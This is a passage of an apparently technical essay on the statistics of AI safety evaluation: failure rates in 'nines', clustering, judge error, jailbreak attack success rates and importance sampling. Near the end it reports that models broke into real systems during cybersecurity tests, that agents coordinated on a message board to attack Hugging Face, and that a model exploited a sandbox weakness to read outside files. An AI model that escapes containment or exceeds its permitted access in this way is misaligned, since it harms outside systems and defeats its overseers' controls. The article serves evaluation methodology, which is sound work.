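| 10 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 3.7 to 4.3 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.10 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
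| 40 | 3.4 | 0.07 | 3.3 to 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.04 | 2.9 to 3.1 |

With a single failure, the confidence interval is so lopsided that the standard error is of little use. Measuring a rate to within 0.1 nines, with 95% confidence, takes about 73 failures. A model with five nines would need about 7.3 million trials to produce that many.

Comparing two models is harder, because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose that model A has 20 failures in 100,000 trials and model B has 40 in another 100,000. The rate ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.693. The standard error of that logarithm is

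√(1/20 + 1/40) = 0.274.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.537, so the 95% interval runs from 0.156 to 1.230 on the log scale, or from 1.2 to 3.4 as a ratio. Model B is probably worse, but its failure rate could be anywhere from 20% higher to more than three times as high. With half as much data (10 failures against 20), the interval would run from 0.9 to 4.3, which includes 1, so the models might be equally safe.

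Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With that many prompts, the expected number of failures is about 37 for one model and 18 for the other, close to the numbers in this example. To detect a drop from 0.001% to 0.0005% with the same probability, the evaluator would need about 3.7 million prompts per model.

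### Why the usual error bars fail

Many evaluations report an error bar based on the normal distribution, or bell curve:

p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.) If there are no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which suggests certainty. If there are only a few, the interval can extend below zero.

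Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage is much worse when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 1% and 100 trials, 37% of tests have no failures, and the formula's interval then always misses the true rate. The same happens with a rate of one in 100,000 and 100,000 trials. So for rare failures, "a few hundred" questions is the wrong threshold, and evaluators should look at the number of failures instead.

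Bowyer's team recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error at each candidate value of p instead of at the observed rate. With zero failures in n trials, the Wilson upper limit is about 3.8/n. They consider the exact interval valid but usually wider than necessary. For safety claims, an interval that is slightly too wide seems better than one that is too narrow.

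### Breadth, depth and clustering

All of these calculations assume independent trials, but safety tests often violate that assumption by sampling many responses to each prompt. Each prompt has its own *elicitation probability*, the chance that a fresh response to it is a failure. An evaluator can use a fixed number of samples to test more prompts or to collect more responses per prompt. More responses per prompt give a good estimate of the elicitation probability for each tested prompt, but no information about untested prompts.

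Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from a large collection and samples 100 responses to each. Two of the prompts fail half the time and the other 98 never fail, so there are 100 failures in 10,000 responses, a rate of 1%. If the responses were 10,000 independent trials, the 95% interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%. But all the failures came from two prompts, and another draw of 100 might have contained no bad prompts, or five. The exact 95% interval for two bad prompts out of 100 is 0.24% to 7.0%, and since each fails half the time, the overall failure rate could be from 0.12% to 3.5%.

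To put this in general terms, let V_between be the variance of the elicitation probabilities across prompts, and V_within the average variance among responses to the same prompt. With N prompts and M responses to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

V_between/N + V_within/(NM).

Raising M shrinks only the second term. The *intraclass correlation* ρ is V_between/(V_between + V_within), the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. Dividing the variance above by what it would be with NM independent trials gives the *design effect*, 1 + (M − 1)ρ, and the *effective sample size* is

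NM / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

In the example, ρ is about 0.5, so the design effect is 50 and the 10,000 responses are worth about 200 independent ones. Sampling more responses per prompt would hardly help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains, for repeated ratings, that the effective number of observations per item can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about two per prompt here.

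Clustering is often this strong in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found an intraclass correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers held about as much information as 407 independent ones. Repeated answers can be nearly identical at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's word choice least random. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 scenarios and 6,750 runs at that setting. Treating the runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

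Different prompts can also form clusters if they come from the same template. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, each underlying rule generates about 45 questions, so the effective sample size is only about 130. Correcting for this widens a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also finds dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks.

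A test with no failures can mislead in the same way. If 100 prompts produce no failures with 100 responses each, applying the rule of three to 10,000 trials gives a bound of 0.03%, or 3.5 nines. That bound is right if the claim concerns only those 100 prompts. But 3% of the prompts in the wider collection could fail every time, and the evaluator might have drawn none of them, so the bound for the collection is 3%, or 1.5 nines. Similarly, Kaur argues that an expert attacker who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial, and that a second trial would need a fresh start by a different person or with a different random seed.

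If new prompts take no extra effort to obtain, the best use of a fixed number of responses is therefore one response per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this from a variance formula like the one above. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives similar advice for a multiple-choice test, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Its method adds questions until they run out, and only then adds rewordings. But good safety prompts are hard to write, and sampling the same prompt many times is the only way to learn how a model responds to someone who keeps sending it.

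### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (February 2026), Broadwater argues for testing each prompt in depth. An evaluator samples the same prompts many times, optionally at higher temperatures, to find failures that a benchmark with one response per prompt might miss. The method is named after the accelerated stress tests that engineers use on electronics.

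Broadwater tested four models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH benchmark. The shallow test sampled three responses per prompt at temperature zero and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1. The deep test sampled 100 responses per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another model judged the responses. Failures included harmful answers, gibberish and answers that avoided a harmful request without explicitly refusing it.

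GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma scored almost the same in the shallow test, at 0.989 and 0.978. In the deep test at temperature zero, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%, or 1.1 and 0.7 nines. GPT-OSS-20B did better in both tests, but the gap was much wider in the deep test. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B under the broad definition, 4.3 times as often if only harmful answers count, and 11.4 times as often if missing refusals count but harmless gibberish does not.

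Depth alone can't explain the contrast, although Broadwater presents it as an effect of depth. Both tests used the same prompts at the same temperature, so three responses per prompt should give the same average as 100, apart from random noise. Applying the shallow test's scoring rule to Gemma's deep results gives a score of about 0.88 instead of 0.978. Something else must have differed between the two runs, perhaps the judging.

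Depth does explain another of Broadwater's findings, that fewer prompts had a perfect record in the deep test. A prompt that elicits a failure 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing three times in a row, but only a 37% chance of passing 100 times in a row. Repeating each prompt many times therefore helps a developer find weak spots. Higher temperatures exposed failures less reliably. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8.

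The method treats every response as an independent trial. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and warns that shared server conditions could cause it to understate the uncertainty. Clustering within prompts is a bigger problem for predicting failures on new prompts, because each model's 9,000 responses at temperature zero cover only 90 prompts. Broadwater does account for this clustering when comparing temperatures, by resampling whole prompts to calculate confidence intervals.

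### The limits of black-box testing

Engineers faced the same testing problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would fail about once every 10¹⁰ hours. Black-box testing, which involves feeding the system inputs and checking its outputs, would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a failure in a single unit. With 10,000 units running in parallel, it would still take 114 years.

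Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem, such as having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two should fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show none, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions failed independently. In a well-known experiment with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more common than independence predicts.

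Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports data from one system in which raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.6 took 11.7 times as much testing in total. Frequent faults show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault that only further testing would reveal.

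Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for what a clean record is worth. If someone with no prior knowledge of a system sees it run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

So it has an even chance of lasting as long again. If we count uses instead of hours, a model with 300,000 clean responses has an even chance of producing another 300,000 without a failure. Its chance of producing another 1.2 billion without a failure, one for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, is about one in 4,000.

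These results limit the number of trials, and trials are much cheaper for a language model than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. Broadwater puts the cost of generating and judging 11,250 responses from a small model at $0.95. At that price, the 300,000 clean trials needed for five nines would cost about $25, and the three billion needed for nine nines about $250,000. It would be harder to find three billion prompts that represent real use and aren't variations on a few thousand templates.

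Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted a similar change in their field 20 years on. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts had moved to whether the test set-up and the program that checks the answers could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

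### What other evidence can add

Evidence from outside the test can justify a stronger prior, but it has to be very strong to make up for a short test. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In their two worked examples, the engineer would have had to put that chance at about 46% in one and 50% in the other before the test.

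A developer's record with earlier products gives only limited support for such belief. If a method has met its target n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will meet it again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last five models all met their safety target, that probability is six in seven, or less than one nine. The figure assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each new model is more capable than the last.

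Proof can help more. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method that proves part of a program's input space safe, so only the rest needs testing. If the unproved part accounts for one use in 1,000, a target of nine nines overall requires only six nines within that part, or about three million clean trials instead of three billion. Such proofs are available for some ordinary software. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a fixed rule that blocks whole classes of request, though it would also block legitimate ones. Some statistical methods also need far fewer samples than plain counting, but they require extra assumptions.

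### Driverless cars

Driverless cars face the same problem. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate no higher than that. This is the rule of three again, 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

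*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the RAND model and others like it relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the binomial distribution. A contributor to a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence.

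Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, did eventually accumulate the miles, mostly by putting its cars into service. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a gain of 0.7 nines. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 208 injuries over that distance, and 82% fewer would be about 37. These figures are rough because they count injuries rather than injury crashes, but they suggest there were enough events for a fairly precise estimate. Human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that the cars are no worse.

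Failures of self-driving cars can also cluster, because cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, much like repeated responses to one prompt. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. The software also changes over the years it takes to collect the miles. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that evidence expires when a model or its tools change, and that operators need to retest whatever the change affects.

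A popular chatbot accumulates exposure far faster than any fleet of cars. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each sent one request a week, the three million trials needed for six nines would take about 25 minutes. But to show that none of those trials failed, a judge would have to check all three million responses, and judges make mistakes.

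## Judging errors and the comparison of published rates

When failures are rare, most of the responses a judge flags as failures can be false alarms. A judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. A model that never failed would still appear to fail at a rate of f, so f limits how many nines an evaluator can measure.

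Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses (four nines), and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A million responses would divide up roughly like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable responses | 5,000 | 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags about 0.51% of responses, so the model appears to have 2.3 nines instead of four. Fewer than 2% of the flagged responses are real failures. If the developer eliminated every failure, the number of flags would fall only from 5,090 to 5,000, and the model would still appear to have 2.3 nines.

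Missed failures distort the figure much less than false alarms do. A judge that missed half of all failures but raised no false alarms would overstate the model's reliability by only 0.3 nines. Misses can still be the more serious error, because they make a model look safer than it is. The missed failures may also be the ones that take the most expertise to recognise.

### Correcting the flagged rate

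An evaluator who knows both error rates can work back to the true failure rate, p. Real failures contribute sp to the flagged rate, q, and acceptable responses contribute f(1 − p), so on average

q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation for q to show how judges bias attack success rates.

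In the example, the correction gives (0.0050895 − 0.005) / 0.895 = 0.0001, which is the true failure rate. But the evaluator has to know f extremely precisely. An evaluator who believed f was 0.49% instead of 0.5% would calculate a failure rate of 0.00021, more than twice the true one, and one who believed it was 0.51% would get a negative number.

To measure f with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points, people would have to label about two million acceptable responses. They would also find about 200 real failures along the way, so they could calculate the failure rate without the judge. Chance variation in the number of flags adds further error. In a million responses, the number of flags has a standard deviation of about 71. After the correction, this becomes a standard deviation of about 80 in the estimated number of failures, compared with an actual number of only 100.

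The correction is much more useful for common failures. If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 45% of attacks, the corrected ASR is 47%. An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate would change the corrected ASR by less than one point.

### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a draft jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standard tests for AI. They sent 1,200 harmful prompts to each of 39 open-weight models, then sent versions altered by various jailbreaks. A language model judged the responses and flagged, on average, 20.1% of those to the plain prompts and 39.9% of those to the altered prompts, or 0.7 and 0.4 nines. If only the 1,200 prompts count as independent, the 95% interval for the first figure is 0.65 to 0.75 nines.

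Errors by the judge could matter far more than that margin. Goel's team applied the jailbreaks to 921 examples with known answers and tested five candidate judges on them. The judge they chose missed 17.1% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. One alternative wrongly flagged only 1.3% of harmless responses but missed 84.8% of harmful ones. The team considered misses the worse error and acknowledged that even the best candidate was not accurate enough for a finished benchmark.

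With these error rates, the corrected average failure rate under attack is 19%, and about 60% of the flags would be false alarms. For plain prompts, the corrected rate is −18%, which is impossible. The judge flagged only 20.1% of all responses to plain prompts, so it can't have wrongly flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. The error rates probably came from jailbroken examples and don't apply to plain ones.

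The grades suggest that the false-positive rate was lower still for some models. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the cut-offs, which correspond to these numbers of nines:

| Grade | Share of responses flagged | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | 3.0 or more |
| Very Good | 0.1% to 7.7% | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| Good | 7.7% to 23.1% | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Fair | 23.1% to 46.3% | 0.3 to 0.6 |
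| Poor | 46.3% or more | 0.3 or less |

Three models received a grade of Very Good on the plain prompts, so the judge's false-positive rate on their responses was at most 7.7%, about a quarter of the rate found when the judge itself was tested.

This variation makes the benchmark's main result, the gap between plain and attacked prompts, hard to interpret. If the judge had the same error rates in both conditions, its false positives would cancel out, and the 19.8-point gap would correspond to a true gap of about 37 points. But if it wrongly flagged 20% of harmless responses to plain prompts and 29.7% of those to attacked prompts, a model that never failed would show a gap of nearly 10 points. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade. The direction of this result is probably right, since jailbreaks usually make models less safe, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

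All the cut-offs except the one for Excellent are multiples of a reference model's flagged rate. Goel and colleagues expect this to compensate for noise in the judging. Relative cut-offs help when the judge is equally harsh on every model, but they can't reveal differences that false alarms have hidden. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the flagged rates for models with true failure rates of 1% and 0.01% would be 5.9% and 5.0%. The two models would probably get the same grade, although one fails 100 times as often as the other.

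No model was graded Excellent, and the sample is too small to establish that grade's standard of three nines. Even if the judge were perfect, a model with no flags on any of the 1,200 prompts would have a 95% upper bound of 0.25% on its failure rate, or 2.6 nines.

### Checking the judge

People can read the flagged responses and discard the false alarms. In the example at the start of this section, perfect reviewers would read 5,090 responses, confirm 90 failures and report 4.05 nines, very close to the truth. They would not see the ten failures that the judge missed. Real reviewers make mistakes, and if they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would report 140 failures, or 3.9 nines.

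A second judge can reduce the amount of reading. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, errs independently, and the evaluator counts only responses that both flag. False alarms then fall from 5,000 to 25, and real failures caught fall from 90 to 81. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, much like the separately written flight programs that Butler and Finelli discussed. If the second judge repeated one in five of the first judge's false alarms, 1,000 would remain, and the tested model would appear to have three nines. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing judges whose designs and developers differ from those of the models they test, so that they are less likely to share blind spots.

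Auditing unflagged responses can reveal missed failures in real use, but it takes a lot of work. Someone who read 3,000 unflagged responses would almost certainly find no failures, and by the rule of three could rule out only a rate above 0.1%. That allows for about 1,000 missed failures per million responses, which, added to the 90 confirmed ones, would put the model at just under three nines. An audit of 30,000 responses that found no failures would support 3.7 nines. Testing the judge on known failures takes less work, but it gives the right sensitivity only if those failures resemble the ones that occur in use.

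Goel and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance how accurately to measure the judge's error rate. The evaluator chooses an acceptable relative error, an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and an error rate below which an absolute limit on the error is enough. People then label responses until the results meet the target. They say that stopping this way often takes about an eighth as many labels. Even if that saving applied to the two million labels in the example, people would still need to provide 250,000. An easier check is to reword prompts or restyle responses and see whether the judge changes its verdict. This exposes some biases but doesn't measure the overall error rate.

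The labels used to test a judge can also be wrong. For a benchmark on code security, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports that a human review of 100 random samples found no labelling errors. This result is still consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. AWS removes disputed samples from scoring instead of relabelling them, so a mistaken challenge can't introduce a wrong label. But if reviewers mostly dispute the hard cases, removing them makes the benchmark easier.

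### What an attack success rate estimates

Two attack success rates (ASRs) may not be comparable even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack achieves a goal drawn at random from a defined range of goals. Defining this probability requires specifying what counts as success, how common each goal is, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources. The test prompts are then a sample of the goals, and the judge is a substitute for the definition of success.

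Chouldechova's team compares this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one, those are facts about the patients in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about other patients and assuming that three-year survival is the right measure of "better".

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two underlying quantities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. *Measurement validity* requires that each ASR accurately estimate its intended quantity. Whether it does depends on both the prompts and the judge.

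The main example of invalid prompts given by Chouldechova's team comes from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Some of its supposedly harmful prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how paid adult websites work. Answering these would not break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading, so the high success rates without a jailbreak (80 to 94% in some categories) are not evidence that the models were dangerous. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova's team considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable.

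A judge's errors can also favour one model over another. In a constructed example, two models both have a true ASR of 50%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first model's responses, and 76% and 16% on the second's. It is right about 80% of the responses from each model, but it reports an ASR of 60% for the first and 46% for the second. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to tell whether a difference between two reported ASRs is real.

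Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that two judges often mistook a harmless behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, but rarely did so with other models. Jailbreaks that make a model produce nonsense may also cause more false alarms than those that leave its writing coherent. Chouldechova's team recommends reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and each jailbreak. This would greatly improve on current practice, but people would have to label many more responses.

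The MLCommons benchmark gives every jailbreak equal weight in its overall score, but Goel and colleagues found that two of its jailbreaks had large effects and one had almost none. Adding weak jailbreaks to the test would therefore make every model look safer. This score estimates how often an attacker would succeed by picking a jailbreak at random, whereas a real attacker would probably choose the ones that work.

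### Best-of-several scoring and temperature

The largest differences that Chouldechova and colleagues describe come from how researchers combine several attempts at a goal. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival method. But they sampled 392 responses per goal with their method (eight at each of 49 settings) and judged the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the rival method got one response per goal. If every goal were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.56% per response would be enough to succeed at least once on 89% of goals within 392 responses, so the figures don't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival method 392 attempts as well.

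To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 prompts. They sampled 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 settings, including higher temperatures than Huang's team had tried. They then calculated the ASR both as the share of single responses that succeeded and as the share of prompts for which at least one of the 49 responses succeeded.

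The single-response ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. As the temperature increased, many prompts that had often worked became less reliable, and more of the prompts that had almost never worked began to work occasionally. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-response average, but they raised the best-of-49 ASR because 49 attempts are often enough for a prompt with a small chance of success to work at least once.

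As a hypothetical example of how large this effect can be, suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do. The ASR is 20% whether the attacker gets one response per prompt or 49. At a higher temperature, the first 20 prompts succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The single-response ASR is still 20%, so a developer who tested only single responses would conclude that temperature made no difference, but the best-of-49 ASR rises to about 94%.

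Repeating plain prompts can also produce a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in Chu's study reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate. With 160 prompts, the 95% interval for the 83% figure is about 76% to 88%. Researchers who report best-of-several scores for a new jailbreak should therefore show that it beats repeating the plain request.

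Best-of-several scoring also multiplies a judge's false alarms. If a model never produced a harmful response, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would still flag at least one response for 22% of goals with 50 attempts each, and for 86% of goals with 392. These figures assume that the judge examines every response and makes independent errors. They would be lower if its errors were concentrated on a few prompts. Checking by hand the response counted as successful for each goal would remove most of this error.

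### Scores in system cards

Developers publish many of their safety results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models, and in related announcements. The figures below differ in their units and in what counts as a failure:

| Source | Published figure | Unit | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% refused | Request in a cyber jailbreak test | 41% | 0.4 |
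| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% refused | Request in a cyber jailbreak test | 8.5% | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Fewer than 0.01% | Monitored completion | Below 0.01% | More than 4.0 |
| Goel and colleagues, 39 models, plain prompts | 79.9% non-violating | Response to a harmful prompt | 20.1% | 0.7 |
| Goel and colleagues, 39 models, jailbroken prompts | 60.1% non-violating | Response to a jailbreak | 39.9% | 0.4 |

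OpenAI's two scores come from the same kind of test, so comparing them is reasonable, and the gain is about 0.7 nines. The precision depends on the number of requests. With 200 independent requests, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra would run from 0.9 to 1.3 nines, and with 2,000 it would run from 1.0 to 1.1. Counting every response except a refusal as a failure may overstate the danger, because a model can fail to give useful help even when it doesn't refuse.

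Anthropic's figure counts only the unwanted actions that its monitoring found, which Anthropic says were aimed at completing the user's task. The figure comes from monitored use, while the GPT-6 Astra figure comes from deliberate attacks, and the two cover different kinds of failure. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 is three nines safer than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's figure is also a rate per completion, so the rate per task could be higher.

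OpenAI says it uses an automatic grader in its tests for disallowed content. One of its main measures, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses without unsafe content. A score of 0.995 would be 2.3 nines, the same as a perfect model would get from the judge in the earlier example. Differences among scores this high may reflect the grader's errors as much as the models' behavior.

A published failure rate also depends on the choice of prompts. OpenAI says it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor on challenging requests from real use and from people trying to break the model, so a failure rate from this test would not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

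A model's name may not identify what the evaluator tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one model with different safeguards. An early version, tested with the separate safety classifiers switched off, rarely refused a set of biology requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Anyone publishing a failure rate therefore has to specify which safeguards were active.

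Some systems also pass a request to a different model when the first one refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators of Claude Fable 5 scored these cases differently. Artificial Analysis included the fallback model's answers in its score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both methods are legitimate, but the results aren't interchangeable, because the first method measures the service a customer receives and the second measures Fable 5 itself.

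### Incidents without a denominator

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. Four incidents in 1,000 test runs would be a failure rate of 0.4%, or 2.4 nines, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.0. Four in a million runs would be 5.4 nines, with an interval from 5.0 to 6.0. With so few incidents, the rate is uncertain by about one nine, and not knowing whether there were 1,000 runs or a million adds three more.

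The failure rate also depends on which runs count as exposure. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Only runs with a live connection could lead to a break-in. If there had been 20 such runs, four incidents would mean a failure rate of 20%, or 0.7 nines, no matter how many properly isolated runs had gone well. That rate would be the relevant one for predicting how a model behaves when containment fails, while the rate over all runs would better describe the testing process as a whole.

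OpenAI's case shows how much the number of failures can depend on the unit counted. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This could count as one failed evaluation or 700 failed agents. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives a failure rate of 58%, but this covers only agents that used the board. Those agents also influenced one another, so they amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent trials.

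Incidents also vary in severity. Anthropic reports that an outside partner testing Claude Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated this as low severity. Adding it to the four break-ins would give a total of five incidents, but they would not all be the same kind of failure.

Incident reports are still useful without a denominator. One confirmed break-in proves that the failure is possible, and an account of how it happened can help developers prevent another. Pan and colleagues use such accounts only to classify the causes of failures, not to calculate rates. They recommend public registries that record how many systems are in use, how many hours of tasks those systems perform or how many times they call other software.

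## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary sampling

An evaluator who samples requests at random needs about ten million responses to find one failure that occurs once in ten million. Rare-event estimation can estimate the failure rate from far fewer responses by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for that change. The two main techniques, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, come from engineering and physics, and researchers have recently adapted both to language models.

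### Importance sampling

Let P(z) be the probability of a request z in ordinary use, and let f(z) be 1 if the model fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the average of f over ordinary requests:

p = Σ P(z) f(z).

The evaluator now chooses another distribution, Q, that favours requests likely to cause failures. Multiplying and dividing by Q(z) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(z) × [P(z)/Q(z)] × f(z).

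This is an average over requests from Q, so the evaluator can draw n requests from Q, multiply each failure by its weight P/Q, and divide the total by n:

estimate = (1/n) Σ f(zᵢ) P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ).

If Q makes a request ten times too common, a failure on that request counts as a tenth of a failure.

Suppose 1% of requests concern drug doses. The model fails on 1% of those and on nothing else, so its overall failure rate is 0.0001, or four nines of reliability. A test of 10,000 ordinary requests would find one failure on average. If the evaluator instead makes half of the 10,000 requests about doses, the test will find about 50. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0001, the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need 500,000 requests to find as many failures.

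The ideal Q would choose each request in proportion to its contribution to the failure rate. If every request either always failed or always passed, each draw from this Q would be a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single draw would give the failure rate. But writing down this distribution requires already knowing p, so evaluators try to approximate it.

Importance sampling can't correct a judge's mistakes, but it reduces the work of finding false alarms. In the test of 10,000 requests, the judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, would flag about 45 real failures and 50 acceptable responses. The weighted flagged rate would still be 0.51%, the same as in ordinary use, because false alarms on requests that aren't about doses have weights of nearly 2. But reviewers would need to read only 95 flagged responses, instead of 5,090, to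 discard the false alarms and arrive at 4.05 nines.

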